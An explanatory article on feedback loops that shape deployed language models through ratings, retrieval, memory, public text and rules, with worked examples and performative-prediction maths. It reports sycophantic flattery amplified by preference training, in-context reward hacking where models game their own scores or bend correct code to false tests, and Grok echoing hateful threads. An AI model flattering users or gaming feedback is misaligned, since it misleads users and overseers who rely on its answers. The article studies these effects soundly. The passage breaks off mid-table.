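# Feedback loops between deployed language models and the users, rules and training data that shape them

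## What the loops are made of

A language model is a computer program that writes by predicting what text should come next. Once a company puts one to use, as a chatbot or inside another product, its answers begin to change what people write and believe, which answers they approve of, and how offices do their work. Some of these changes later alter the model's own outputs, and this circular dependence is called a feedback loop.

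Suppose a woman shows a chatbot her plan to leave her job and open a bakery on eight months' savings. The plan is weak because it has no figure for rent, but the chatbot calls it bold and well prepared. She is pleased and clicks the thumbs-up. The company adds the click and the conversation to the training data for its next version, along with many thousands of similar clicks. Training on them makes the next version more likely to praise users, and that praise brings in more thumbs-up. If the bakery later closes, nobody clicks anything, so the failure never enters the data.

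The bakery is invented, but there is evidence for the links. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down in ChatGPT may send the entire conversation into training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. People also seem to reward sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user when accuracy or the user's interest calls for something else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on conflicts between people, with 1,604 participants. One used written scenarios and the other used live chats about the participants' own lives. In both, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and were more willing to return to the model that gave them. These results come from questionnaires rather than clicks in a product,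 so they make the second link likely but don't measure it.

### How approval gets into a model

Developers train a chatbot in stages. In the first stage, pretraining, the model repeatedly guesses the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". The model's guesses are close to random at first, but each correction slightly adjusts its weights, the many numbers that determine its output, until "right", "around" and "back" become likely endings.

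A pretrained model can continue a text, but it is not yet a good assistant. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains it on example prompts paired with responses worth imitating, such as a business plan and a candid critique of it. Preference training then moves the model towards responses that people prefer. People compare answers and pick the better one, and because nobody can rate every answer, the developer usually trains a second model on those choices to score new answers. This score is a reward signal, which training uses to make similar responses more or less likely. Some reward signals, such as whether code passes its tests, do not depend on opinion.

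Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how a small bias among raters can grow at this stage. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In their idealised case, training gives each response a new probability in proportion to

old probability × e^(λ × reward)

where λ stands for how hard training pushes towards high scores. Take a model that endorses weak plans half of the time, and raters who choose the endorsing answer in 60 of 100 comparisons. Under the standard method of turning choices into scores, endorsing answers then earn about 0.4 more reward than critical ones. If all answers of each sort score alike, a push of λ = 1 produces a model that endorses 60% of weak plans. At λ = 5 the figure is 88%, from the same mild taste among the raters. The starting point matters a good deal: a model that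 endorsed only 1% of weak plans to begin with would reach about 7% under the stronger push. Shapira and his co-authors offer this as the mechanism behind public accounts of sycophantic releases, among them OpenAI's of its 2025 trouble with GPT-4o.

A model can be sycophantic without having learned it from user feedback. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) tested 13 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training, on multiple-choice questions. The tendency to defer to a claim in the question ("I think the answer is B") was already present after pretraining, before any human ratings. The tendency to give up a correct answer when the user objects appeared later. When told only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", pretrained models mostly kept their answers, while the finished models dropped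 more than half of the answers they had held with little confidence. This tendency did not always come from preference training either. In the Tülu-3 family, it was strongest after supervised fine-tuning, and preference training reduced it. Several stages of training could therefore have caused the sycophancy found in a deployed model, so attributing it to a feedback loop requires separate evidence of the loop.

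### What the model reads before it answers

Ordinary use does not change the model's weights. It changes the context, which is everything the model reads before answering. The context includes the conversation so far and the system prompt. The system prompt is a set of instructions that the provider (the company that trains and offers the model) or the deployer (the organisation that puts it to use) places before the conversation, usually hidden from the user.

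The surrounding software may add more text to the context. With retrieval, it searches a collection of documents, such as a company's handbook or the web, and copies the relevant passages into the context. Tools are functions the model can call, such as a calculator or a booking system, and their results come back as text. Some tools also let the model change documents, so a model that can edit the company handbook may later retrieve a page it changed itself. Memory consists of notes that the software keeps from earlier conversations and inserts into later ones. If a note records that the woman has a well-prepared plan for a bakery, that description will already be in the context when the model answers her question about a loan.

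In *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues, 2026), 992 people sought advice from a model on each of five days. One version of the model drew on earlier conversations, another on a survey that participants had filled in beforehand, and a third had no personal information. Users of the personalised versions differed from the rest in how they sought advice and shared information. Only the version that drew on earlier conversations creates a loop from one day to the next, because the model's answers become part of its context the following day, while the survey responses stay the same.

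### Four ways back

A change can return to the model by four routes, and they differ most in speed.

| Route | What carries the change | Usual delay | Does it change the weights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | Conversation, memories, retrieved documents, tool results | Seconds to days | No |
| Ratings and chat logs | Thumbs, comments, saved conversations | Days to months | Yes, through training |
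| Public text | Web pages, papers, code, transcripts | Months to years | Yes, through training |
| Rules | Provider policies, deployer instructions, laws | Days to years | Sometimes |

Feedback through context is the fastest kind and the easiest to stop. Starting a new conversation with memory turned off removes most of it, and ChatGPT's Temporary Chat doesn't use the conversation to create memories or train models.

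Whether ratings and logs return to training depends on the kind of account. OpenAI may train on the conversations of individual users who have not opted out, but excludes business customers' data by default. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has a similar default for its commercial products, with an exception for feedback. According to *Is my data used for model training?*, when a user clicks the thumbs button, Anthropic stores the whole related conversation for up to five years and may use it in training. In a workplace that shares nothing else, these conversations may be the only data available for training, and they come only from employees who choose to click. The owner of a team account can switch the button off.

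The loop can also form before a model's public release. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), written for Claude Opus 5, lists data from employees' use of internal versions as a possible source of training data.

Public text takes longer, because people must publish it and a developer must collect it. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) gives a crawling period from about March 2013 to May 2026. The model reached the European market on 3 September 2026, so the newest crawled pages were at least three months old at release. The delay can be shorter. Anthropic's crawling for Claude Opus 5 ran into July 2026, and the model came out on 23 July. Retrieval can also bring a page into a model's context on the day it appears. Some text never leaves the company, such as the synthetic data from GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that OpenAI used in training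 GPT-6 Astra.

Rules are the route whose speed varies most. A deployer whose customers complain about flattery can add a line to the system prompt the same afternoon. A provider can change how much feedback arrives by the other routes, as Anthropic did in 2025. Under its *Updates to our consumer terms*, users had to decide after 8 October whether to allow training on their chats, and the company would keep the data for five years if they agreed and for 30 days if they did not. Governments move more slowly. The European Union's AI Act came into force on 1 August 2024, and the AI Office's *Explanatory notice and template for the public summary of training content* puts the start of providers' duty to publish such summaries a year later. Enforcement began on 2 August 2026, according to AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project that grades the summaries. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+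 for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and Claude Opus 5's a C and a D+. The documents show that a route exists but give almost no information about how much feedback passes through it.

### Loops that grow and loops that correct

A reinforcing loop enlarges an initial change on each pass, as with the praise for the bakery, while a damping loop shrinks it. Engineers often call these positive and negative feedback, which can be confusing because many readers take "negative" to mean harmful. Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, point to a survey that calls a loop "negative" because it increases reoffending, though engineers would call that loop positive. They also warn against equating reinforcement with runaway growth. A reinforcing loop can level off, for example once the model praises every plan it sees, and a damping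 loop can overshoot and swing back and forth. Much of a loop's behavior depends on feedback strength, which is how much of a change in the deployed model returns in the data for the next one.

Damping loops are often worth having. OpenAI asks users to click thumbs-down when ChatGPT gives an answer unrelated to the question. Suppose a shop's chatbot quotes the wrong refund period. Customers report it, someone corrects the document that retrieval supplies, and both the error and the reports stop. The same kind of button caused the harm in the bakery case, but the two cases differ in what the user can judge when clicking. A customer who has the shop's terms can see that 14 days is wrong, while the owner of a new business plan has no such way to check praise for it and has reason to hope the praise is deserved.

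*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) compares two medical examples that don't involve language models. In one, a hospital model flags a patient as likely to return after discharge, staff arrange extra follow-up, and the patient stays well. In the other, a model predicts that a patient will die, doctors withdraw treatment, and the patient dies. The first prediction prevents the outcome it forecast, as intended, while the second helps bring its outcome about. But even the useful loop can fail if the hospital retrains the model on records that show the good outcomes and omit the extra follow-up. The model may then learn to rate such patients as low risk, and they would stop getting the follow-up that kept them well.

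### When the circle does not close

Many effects that people describe as feedback run in one direction only. After ChatGPT's release, words that it overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", rose abruptly in some 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. The analysis reported in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) attributes the rise to the model, which is good evidence that a model changed its users. The loop closes only if the changed speech also enters a later model's training data and alters what that model writes. This could happen, since OpenAI lists more than a million hours of audio in GPT-6 Astra's training data, including conversational material, partly as transcripts. But the podcast figures don't show whether the changed speech has affected any later model.

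Pagan and colleagues also hold that a decision that alters an outcome forms a loop only if something later uses that outcome, for instance as training data. Regular retraining does not create a loop by itself. If the model's own decisions have not affected the new data, retraining only updates the model to reflect changes in the world.

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2023) gives a small example of a complete feedback loop. A data set holds photographs of female health workers, 67% of them labelled "nurse", and nothing in the pictures distinguishes doctors from nurses. A model that always picks the more likely label therefore labels every new picture "nurse". If users post as many of these machine-labelled pictures as the data set already held, and the developer adds them all to it, the share labelled "nurse" rises to 83%. A model that instead assigns "nurse" to a random two thirds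 of new pictures leaves the share at 67%, even though its outputs also return to the data.

### Earlier loops

Recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or articles a website shows, had this problem before chatbots did. They learn from clicks, and users can click only on what the system has shown them. Pagan and colleagues simulated a platform of 1,000 users in two groups of nearly equal size, one of which was less interested in a certain item. Users who did not get the recommendation left, and newcomers tended to resemble those who had stayed. After 10,000 steps, the less interested group had fallen from 504 members to 89. In another run, new clicks made the system more accurate by correcting its initial underestimate of one group's interest. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) treats the echo chambers of recommender systems as the closest precedent for what language models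 may do to opinion, and warns that personalisation merely replaces one large echo chamber with a small one for each user.

The theory goes back to the twentieth century, when economists and sociologists, including Robert Merton and Herbert Simon, argued over whether anyone can predict events that respond to the prediction. Perdomo (2025) recounts this debate in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* and argues that accurate prediction is always possible, but that accurate predictions are often undesirable, so a model's accuracy doesn't prove that its loop is harmless. In 2020, Perdomo and others named the machine-learning version performative prediction, the study of models whose deployment changes the data they are later trained and judged on. The term "performative" comes from the philosophy of language, where saying "I apologize" performs the apology. *Dissecting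 Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the idea with a navigation system whose prediction of the fastest road out of a concert draws drivers to that road and congests it.

Language models widen the old problem because they write material as well as rank it. Their outputs can return to them as training text, in addition to click data. In the extreme case, called model collapse, a model repeatedly trained on such text loses first rare content and then quality. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) treats this loop as a case of performative prediction and finds that a relatively small amount of real data in each round is enough to keep training stable.

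## Tracing what shapes an answer and where the answer goes next

Whether a product contains a feedback loop depends on how its parts connect, and often nobody in the company knows all the connections. Mapping them starts with listing everything that goes into an answer and everywhere the answer goes afterwards. A loop is possible wherever a path leads from one of those destinations back to one of the inputs.

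An invented retailer of cordless garden tools has a support assistant that runs on a provider's model and answers customers in a chat window. Employees watch the chats, take over the difficult ones and, when they like one of the assistant's replies, press a button that saves it as a help page. The assistant searches these help pages before it answers. In April, customers start complaining that the shop won't replace batteries that the assistant had described as covered. The guarantee lasts two years for tools but only one for batteries, and the assistant has been giving two years for both.

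### Drawing the map

Tracing an answer starts with its inputs, which are the model version and everything the assistant reads: the customer's messages, a system prompt, passages from the help pages and the guarantee terms, results from the order system, and notes from earlier chats that tailor its answers to that customer. The problem with the battery answers may lie in any of these inputs, not just the model. In *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, Jarmak (2026) reviewed 164 scholarly works and 100 records from practitioners and found that many apparent model failures start elsewhere in the system.

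The most reliable way to make this list is to take one complete request, exactly as the software sent it to the model, and trace every passage in it to its source. A design document is no substitute because it describes what the engineers meant to send, which may differ from what the software sent.

The second list contains the places that store the answer, the people and programs that read it, and whatever they do because of it. The person drawing the map traces each path onwards until it stops or reaches an input, which closes it. They also note each link's delay, its owner, who is the person able to cut it, and whether a log records it. The delays along a closed path add up to the time an error takes to go round once. Without a log, nobody can tell later whether a passage came from the assistant or from someone who had checked the facts.

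| Link | Delay | Owner | Does a log record it? | Closed path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Help pages → answer | Seconds | Help-page editor | Yes | A |
| Answer → employee's screen | Seconds | Support manager | Yes | A |
| Employee's screen → saved help page | About three days | Nobody | Only the page's date | A |
| Saved help page → search index | One night | IT | Yes | A |
| Answer → claim in the order system | Minutes | Warehouse | Yes, under an employee's name | B |
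| Order system → answer | Seconds, once the customer returns | IT | Yes | B |
| Answer → customer's rating → weekly report | Up to a week | Support manager | Yes | C |
| Weekly report → new system prompt → answer | Weeks | Support manager | No, each edit overwrites the last | C |
| Answer → customer's next message or forum post | Seconds to weeks | Nobody | Messages only | D |
| Customers' messages → answer | Seconds | Nobody | Yes | D |
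| Guarantee terms → answer | Seconds | Legal department | Yes | None |
| Answer → monthly cost report | A month | Finance | Yes | None |

Path A takes about four days, so an error could go through it seven times in a month. Its weakest point is the save button, which no one is responsible for and which doesn't record where the text came from. Path B is easier to overlook. If an employee files a claim because the assistant described a battery as covered, the order record will show a battery replaced under guarantee, and the assistant will read that record when the same customer asks about a second battery.

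Path D runs inside every chat, where answers may change what a customer believes, and also between customers. For example, someone who gets a free battery posts the exchange on a gardening forum, and other people then use the same wording in their own chats. Fybish and Susnjak describe a similar reaction in hospitals, where a patient who knows that high-risk cases get extra follow-up may exaggerate symptoms to get it.

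The assistant's writing can't change the guarantee terms, so they are the only source in the table suitable for checking all the others. The retailer's contract keeps its chats out of the provider's training data, so all four closed paths work without changing the model's weights.

### Changing one input at a time

A feedback loop that is closed on paper may have almost no effect. To find out how much an input matters, the retailer changes that input, keeps everything else the same and compares the answers. It takes 50 battery questions from the log, each with the context the assistant had at the time, and generates four answers to each because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

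| What the retailer changes | Answers giving batteries two years (of 200) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 |
| Nothing, second run | 116 |
| A bare one-line system prompt | 118 |
| No customer notes | 121 |
| The previous model version | 112 |
| Without one saved help page | 22 |

From chance alone, a count of 120 in 200 has a standard deviation of at most √(200 × 0.6 × 0.4), or about 7, and the difference between two such counts has a standard deviation of at most about 10. The first five rows therefore can't be distinguished from one another, but the last row can be distinguished from them. The retailer wanted to test last month's system prompt but couldn't because, as the map shows, each edit had overwritten the one before.

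This test shows only that the page affects the assistant's answers. To check whether the answers also affected the page, the retailer searches its chat log and finds the page's sentences in a reply the assistant wrote on 3 March, two days before the page appeared. The two links together make the path a working loop.

The 22 wrong answers that remain matter as much as the 98 that disappeared. They occur because the search software splits the guarantee terms into short passages, and the exception for batteries is in a different passage from the two-year promise. If the retailer only deletes the page, the assistant will still make the mistake in about one answer in nine, and an employee will eventually save it again. A lasting repair has to keep the exception next to the promise and make someone responsible for what employees save.

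Rerunning stored questions also helps separate the loop's effects from outside causes. Fybish and Susnjak distinguish changes in data caused by a model's own deployment from changes that would have happened anyway, such as an ageing population. A new range of batteries in the spring could raise the number of complaints without any loop, but it can't change the 50 test questions.

Counting how many answers change when part of a prompt is removed can mislead, so somebody also has to read the answers. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (2026) gives the example of a prompt with an arithmetic puzzle about workers' output. The test removes each of the prompt's three parts in turn and samples five answers each time. All five answers changed without the request to convert the units. Only one changed without the size of the job and the workers' speeds, which the calculation needs, because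 the model made small guesses that mostly matched its usual answer.

Inputs can also depend on each other. *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (2026) reports on agents, which are models that work through tasks in steps and use tools. These agents had learned from earlier tasks through both a memory and adjusted weights. One agent solved 43.8% of a set of software tasks with both, 32.1% with the weights alone and 23.6% with the memory alone. On tasks in a simulated world of apps, agents with the memory alone kept most of their performance, while those with the adjusted weights alone did worse than an agent that had learned nothing. The agents had met all of these tasks before, so the figures can reflect memorised solutions. Still, an input that seems unimportant in one kind of work may be decisive in another, so the retailer should repeat its test on questions about deliveries before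 it declares the customer notes harmless.

The method is harder to apply when several inputs have changed at once. In March and April 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant, complained that its quality had dropped. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* gives three causes: the company had lowered the default amount of reasoning, a bug kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning from some sessions, and a new line in the system prompt limited the length of replies. Each change reached different users on a different schedule, so they looked like one broad and inconsistent decline. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem with the new line. Anthropic discovered its effect, a 3% drop on one evaluation, only when engineers removed lines from the prompt and ran a wider set of tests. Investigators can use a dated record of every change to every input to decide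 where to start, though such a record would not have prevented the decline.

### When a model retrieves its own answers

Experiments suggest that a loop such as path A can become strong very quickly. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith (2026) had models answer questions from retrieved web pages, a method called retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). They then turned some of the answers into articles, added these to the pages and asked again. They ran 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, such as which video games are the best of all time, with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In 79.6% of the simulations the answers collapsed, meaning all ten answers in a round named the same items or, for more general questions, paraphrased one another. Runs without any of the model's own articles did not collapse.

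A single article was enough to start the process. In one set of 101 questions, about 3% had collapsed before the models saw any of their own articles, 23% after one article replaced an original page, and only 29% after every page was replaced. The models cited their own articles 38.9% of the time, against 9.4% for other AI-written pages and 7.4% for pages by people. Part of the gap reflects how directly the articles answered the question. But among pages with top scores for directness, organisation and relevance, the models still cited their own 38.2% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the rest.

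These simulations left out the other material that people would keep publishing, so they probably overstate the likelihood of collapse on the open web. Druck and Smith do not claim to have found collapse in live products. They ran a detector on the pages that ChatGPT cited for their questions in June 2026, and it classed 42.7% as wholly or partly AI-written, but it could not identify which of those pages came from ChatGPT's own answers.

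A company's help pages are a smaller and more closed collection than the web, so the result may apply to them more strongly. Druck and Smith left out factual questions because everybody wants the answers to those to agree on what is correct. The garden-tool retailer wouldn't benefit from varied answers about batteries either. The harm in its case would be that the answers settle on whichever version an employee happened to save first, correct or not.

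Monitoring the accuracy of answers may not reveal a feedback loop. Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), in *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, took 1,000 questions with ten web documents each and added one AI-written document per question in each of 20 rounds. By the end, AI-written text made up 67% of the documents. Under a standard keyword-based search, it filled 81% of the top ten results and received 87% of the citations, but the accuracy of the answers only fell from 68.2% to 67.7%. In an earlier experiment, *Spiral of Silence* (2024), the search also became worse at finding correct documents over repeated rounds, by about a fifth on average, while the answers stayed about as good.

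Accuracy may have held steady in the 2026 experiment partly because the AI-written documents were correct more often than the originals (67% versus 52%). It could change if the added documents were worse. Either way, the retailer would learn more by counting how many retrieved passages began as the assistant's own replies, which it can do only if the save button records their origin.

### Feedback within a single task

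Some feedback loops take only minutes and occur within a single task. An agent writes something, receives a score or an error message, and revises its work. If the feedback poorly reflects what the user wants, the revisions can raise the score while making the result worse. Researchers call this in-context reward hacking because it happens in the model's context, without changing its weights.

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) used the same model as both judge and author of college application essays. The model scored an essay from 1 to 10 against a written rubric and suggested improvements, then rewrote the essay accordingly, for five rewrites in all. The study started from 23 essays by real applicants and varied whether each role was shown one or three earlier rounds, which produced 92 sequences of essays for each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.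 Three people with a background in the humanities then graded every version by the same rubric, and none of them saw two versions of the same essay.

The judge and the human graders roughly agreed on the original essays. With GPT-3.5, the judge then scored the rewritten essays much higher than people did, and the human scores fell in the last round. Grammar and punctuation was the only part of the rubric on which both scores kept rising. A second judge, the same model without the revision history, stayed close to the human graders, so a general weakness of AI judges does not explain the gap. The gap depended on the author and judge having read the same history, and it was no longer statistically significant when one saw more rounds than the other. The problem was milder with GPT-4, and the human scores rose again towards the end.

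In another 2024 study, a different Pan and colleagues used the same term for harm to something the score didn't measure. They report that when a model kept rewriting tweets to attract more engagement from simulated users, it also made the tweets more toxic.

Both experiments used models that are now old, but later work on programming agents found that better models still had the weakness. *COBALT* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) swapped the expected results of two tests in each of 184 programming problems, so that a correct program would fail them. Over eight further attempts, all six models lost accuracy, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, both from 2025. GPT-5 tended to change a correct program to suit the false result and change it back when a sound test followed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept getting worse, although it had improved with each attempt on the original tests. Crude tricks,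 such as writing the expected result straight into the program, were fairly rare. More often the models treated their first reading of the problem as mistaken and solved a different problem, which is harder for a reviewer to notice.

This shows what false feedback can do, but not how often agents receive it. Training can reduce the weakness or make it worse. Training one small model to improve programs using test results raised the number of such errors from 229 to 855. Adding examples with deliberately false results reduced the number to 85, but the resulting model did slightly worse on a separate set of problems. Chen and colleagues suspect that it had become too reluctant to accept correct feedback.

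A mistake of this kind ends with the task unless the agent keeps something from it. Many agents do, by storing records of their past work or general rules drawn from it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a wrong rule can return after it is deleted. The agent stores records of the work it did while following the rule, and it can later draw the same rule from those records. In their experiments, agents did better when they worked out rules for the current task and then discarded them than when they stored them. On simulated household tasks, Llama-4-Scout succeeded 54.7% of the time when it discarded its rules and 26.7% when it stored them. For the stronger Qwen3-Coder-Next, the figures were 96.0% and 92.7%.

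So storing rules did harm here, but the evidence that errors came back through the records is weaker because it rests on associations between earlier and later rules. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) tests part of that route more directly. It compares an agent that learned from its own stored actions with one that received the same examples with the actions corrected, and their performance differed immediately. Anyone drawing the map could borrow a practice from Wang and colleagues, who attach to each record a list of the rules the agent was shown at the time. The list shows what the agent had read, and testing the agent without a rule can then show whether that rule mattered. The garden-tool retailer has the same problem, because deleting the help page leaves behind every order record that employees created while the page was up.

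### Grok in July 2025

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, reads the surrounding thread before replying to posts on the social network X. On 8 July 2025 it began posting antisemitic replies and praise of Hitler, and at one point called itself "MechaHitler". According to xAI, whose explanation is quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), an update the previous evening had accidentally restored old instructions, which stayed in use for 16 hours.

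To find the cause, xAI removed and varied parts of the instructions, the same kind of test as the retailer's. It identified three passages, which told Grok not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct", to reflect the tone and context of the post, and to reply like a human and "keep it engaging". According to xAI, these passages led Grok to prioritize agreeing with earlier posts in a thread, including hateful ones, over answering responsibly or refusing. The statement thus documents the link from users' posts to Grok's replies. Because Grok's replies appear in the same threads, they may also have pushed its later replies further in the same direction, but showing that would require separate evidence.

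Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a second statement from a few days later, in which xAI explains a fault in its new model, Grok 4. When asked for its surname, Grok 4 had none, so it searched the web and found the viral meme about "MechaHitler". People had joked online about an outburst by one version, and within days the jokes were shaping what the next version wrote about itself, completing the loop without any new training. When users asked for its opinion, the model also looked up what xAI or Musk had published on the subject in order to match it.

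xAI repaired both faults through the system prompt. The new text told the model to distrust outside sources about its own identity, to avoid searching in such cases, and not to base its answers on the beliefs of "past Grok", Musk or xAI. This cuts the link between the search results and the answer. The meme stays on the web, where any other model with a search tool can still find it.

xAI had been publishing Grok's system prompts, which should have made the first episode easier to trace from outside. But Willison noticed that the line about political correctness did not appear anywhere in the published history. Anyone who had mapped Grok's inputs from those files would have missed an instruction that xAI itself held responsible.

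### Links that maps often miss

Shared documents are easy to miss because they usually belong to another team. The retailer's help-page editor may see the pages as information for customers, while the engineers who built the assistant see them as a source of facts, so neither has a reason to ask whether the assistant writes them. The same applies to meeting notes, internal wikis and customer records, and a second assistant may read any of these. Druck and Smith mention a 2025 simulation in which several models that shared one collection of documents became more alike over time.

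Code repositories are shared documents too, and AI now writes much of their content. In July 2026, Willison reported that Claude Tag, an Anthropic assistant that works inside Slack, was landing 65% of the product engineering changes made by the Claude Code team. Agents that later work on that code will read it as an example of how the team does things. The figure doesn't show that the code is getting worse or more uniform, and people still review critical changes by hand. The team increasingly relies on automated review for less critical parts, and how well that corrects mistakes depends on the model doing the review. When Anthropic reran its automated review on the changes behind the bug that deleted Claude's reasoning, Opus 4.7 found the fault once it had access to the related repositories, and Opus 4.6 did not.

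Text from other agents often looks like ordinary data. Suppose the retailer's warehouse uses an agent to summarise chats, and its summary repeats a mistake by the support assistant: "battery covered until 2028". The assistant later finds this in the order record, with nothing to show that the claim was originally its own. The claim now appears to have support from two agents, although the summary only repeated what the assistant had said. Jarmak notes that errors travel downstream through a chain of agents but can remain local in a shared system that tracks where each item came from.

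The hardest link to log is an employee's rewriting of a model's answer in their own words for a help page. Searching the chat log for matching sentences would have caught the saved battery page, but it won't catch a paraphrase, and neither will an AI detector. Druck and Smith point out that an article by a person can carry a model's answer back to the model, for instance when a film writer asks ChatGPT for a list of the best films and then writes the piece unaided. Their experiments did not cover such articles, so they don't show whether a rewritten answer influences the model as strongly as a copied one. The retailer can still protect itself by requiring every help page to name the clause of the guarantee terms that supports it, because an editor can check the page against that clause without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it.

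## Calculating whether a loop grows or fades

A map shows that a model's answers can return to it, but not whether an error will fade within weeks, settle at a lasting size, or grow every time the company retrains the model. The outcome depends mainly on the strength of the feedback, and for a simple loop we can calculate it in a few lines of arithmetic.

### Stable and optimal models

The theory of performative prediction starts with a rule that gives, for every possible model, the data people would produce if that model were in use. Researchers call this rule the distribution map and write it D(θ), where θ stands for the model's weights. They measure errors with a loss, a number that rises as predictions get worse. In ordinary machine learning, all candidate models are evaluated on the same data, so the best model is the one with the lowest loss. When the data depends on which model is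 in use, "best" can mean two different things.

A stable point is a model that has the lowest possible loss on the data its own deployment produces, so retraining on those data returns the same model. An optimal model is the one with the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data its own deployment would produce.

Sanguino Bautiste, Kehrenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Strategically Deceptive Model Deployment in Performative Prediction*, illustrate the difference with a bank that predicts whether applicants will repay a loan. Suppose the bank predicts a repayment probability of 1/2 + θ for applicants with a steady job and 1/2 − θ for those without. The true probabilities are

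1/2 + (μ + εθ) with a steady job, and 1/2 − (μ + εθ) without

where μ is the difference that the job makes anyway and ε is how strongly the bank's prediction affects repayment. Such an effect can arise because the bank charges applicants it considers risky a higher interest rate, which makes them more likely to default. With squared error as the loss, the stable point is θ = μ/(1 − ε) and the optimal model is θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the results are as follows.

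| Model | θ | Predicted repayment with a steady job | Actual repayment | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores the feedback | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Optimal | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The optimal model is optimal only in the sense that it has the lowest loss, and its predictions for both groups are wrong. It exaggerates the gap between the groups, which widens the real gap and lowers the loss, because outcomes are easier to predict when repayment rates are further from 50%. Applicants without a steady job are worse off, since 23% of them repay under the optimal model and 25% under the stable one.

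Plain retraining cannot target the optimal model, because the data come from the model in use and don't show how people would respond to a different one. Optimality is also harder to verify than stability. Kehrenberg and colleagues explain that one model's data are enough to check that it is stable, but confirming that it is optimal requires comparing it with every other candidate, each on the data it would produce. A company that keeps retraining can therefore expect at most a stable point, and may not reach one.

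### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, proved that retraining settles on a single stable point if the model influences the data weakly enough. Their condition combines three quantities. Sensitivity, ε, is the most that the data can shift for each unit of change in the weights. L limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change, and γ is the least amount by which the loss curves upwards. Retraining settles if

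ρ = ε × L / γ < 1

because each retraining multiplies the distance between any two models by at most ρ. Curvature matters because a loss with a sharp minimum holds the best model nearly in place when the data shift, while a flat one lets it slide a long way.

Under similar conditions, low sensitivity also keeps the stable model close to the optimal one. But Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues cite later work in which retraining settled far from the optimum, or failed to settle, under simple and realistic kinds of feedback.

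Retraining may never settle when a small change in the prediction causes a jump in behaviour. Suppose an app forecasts how full a beach will be, on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecast is one half or more, everybody stays at home, and if it is lower, everybody comes. A forecast of 1 empties the beach, so retraining changes the forecast to 0. That fills the beach, so retraining changes it back to 1, and the cycle repeats forever because no stable forecast exists. The forecast with the smallest error is one half, which is still off by one half because everybody stays at home.

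Such jumps are common wherever an organisation acts on a cut-off. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) gives the example of public schools in Wisconsin that offer extra help to pupils whose predicted chance of graduating falls below a threshold. Actual graduation rates jump at that threshold.

Language models don't meet the 2020 conditions either, because the loss of a large neural network does not form a single smooth bowl around one best set of weights. Farina and Perdomo avoid these conditions by letting the developer choose at random among several models. They prove that a broad family of ordinary training methods, including gradient descent on convex losses, produces a series of models whose random mixture is stable, however strongly the models influence the data. A single stable model may not exist when influence is strong, or finding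 it may take an impractical amount of computation. The app could use a mixture by picking at random between a forecast just below one half and one just above it. The beach would be full half the time, and no other forecast would do noticeably better on those data. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for such mixtures with fewer deployments.

### A recursion for one prediction

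Hardt, a co-author of the 2020 paper, tracks a model's predictions instead of its weights in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, which makes the calculation much shorter. He assumes that the average outcome after deployment has two parts:

average outcome = αf* + β × current prediction

The stable signal, f*, is the part of the outcome that does not depend on the model, and α is its weight. The other part is the model's own influence, with feedback strength β. Under squared error the best possible prediction is the average outcome, so a retrained model predicts exactly that:

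next prediction = αf* + β × current prediction

The bank's retraining follows the same pattern, with 0.2 + 0.2 × the current θ, which settles at 0.25.

Hardt's example is a video platform, but the same arithmetic applies to an invented chatbot that tells stories. A model predicts how many minutes users will spend on each kind of story, and the chatbot offers the kinds with the longest predicted times first. Without promotion, users would spend 2 minutes on detective stories, so αf* = 2. Promotion adds 0.6 minutes for each predicted minute, so β = 0.6. If the model first predicts 8 minutes, users spend 2 + 0.6 × 8 = 6.8 minutes, and the retrained model predicts 6.8.

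| Retrainings | β = 0.6 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.1, penalty 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| 1 | 6.8 | 10.8 | 7.2 |
| 2 | 6.08 | 13.88 | 6.61 |
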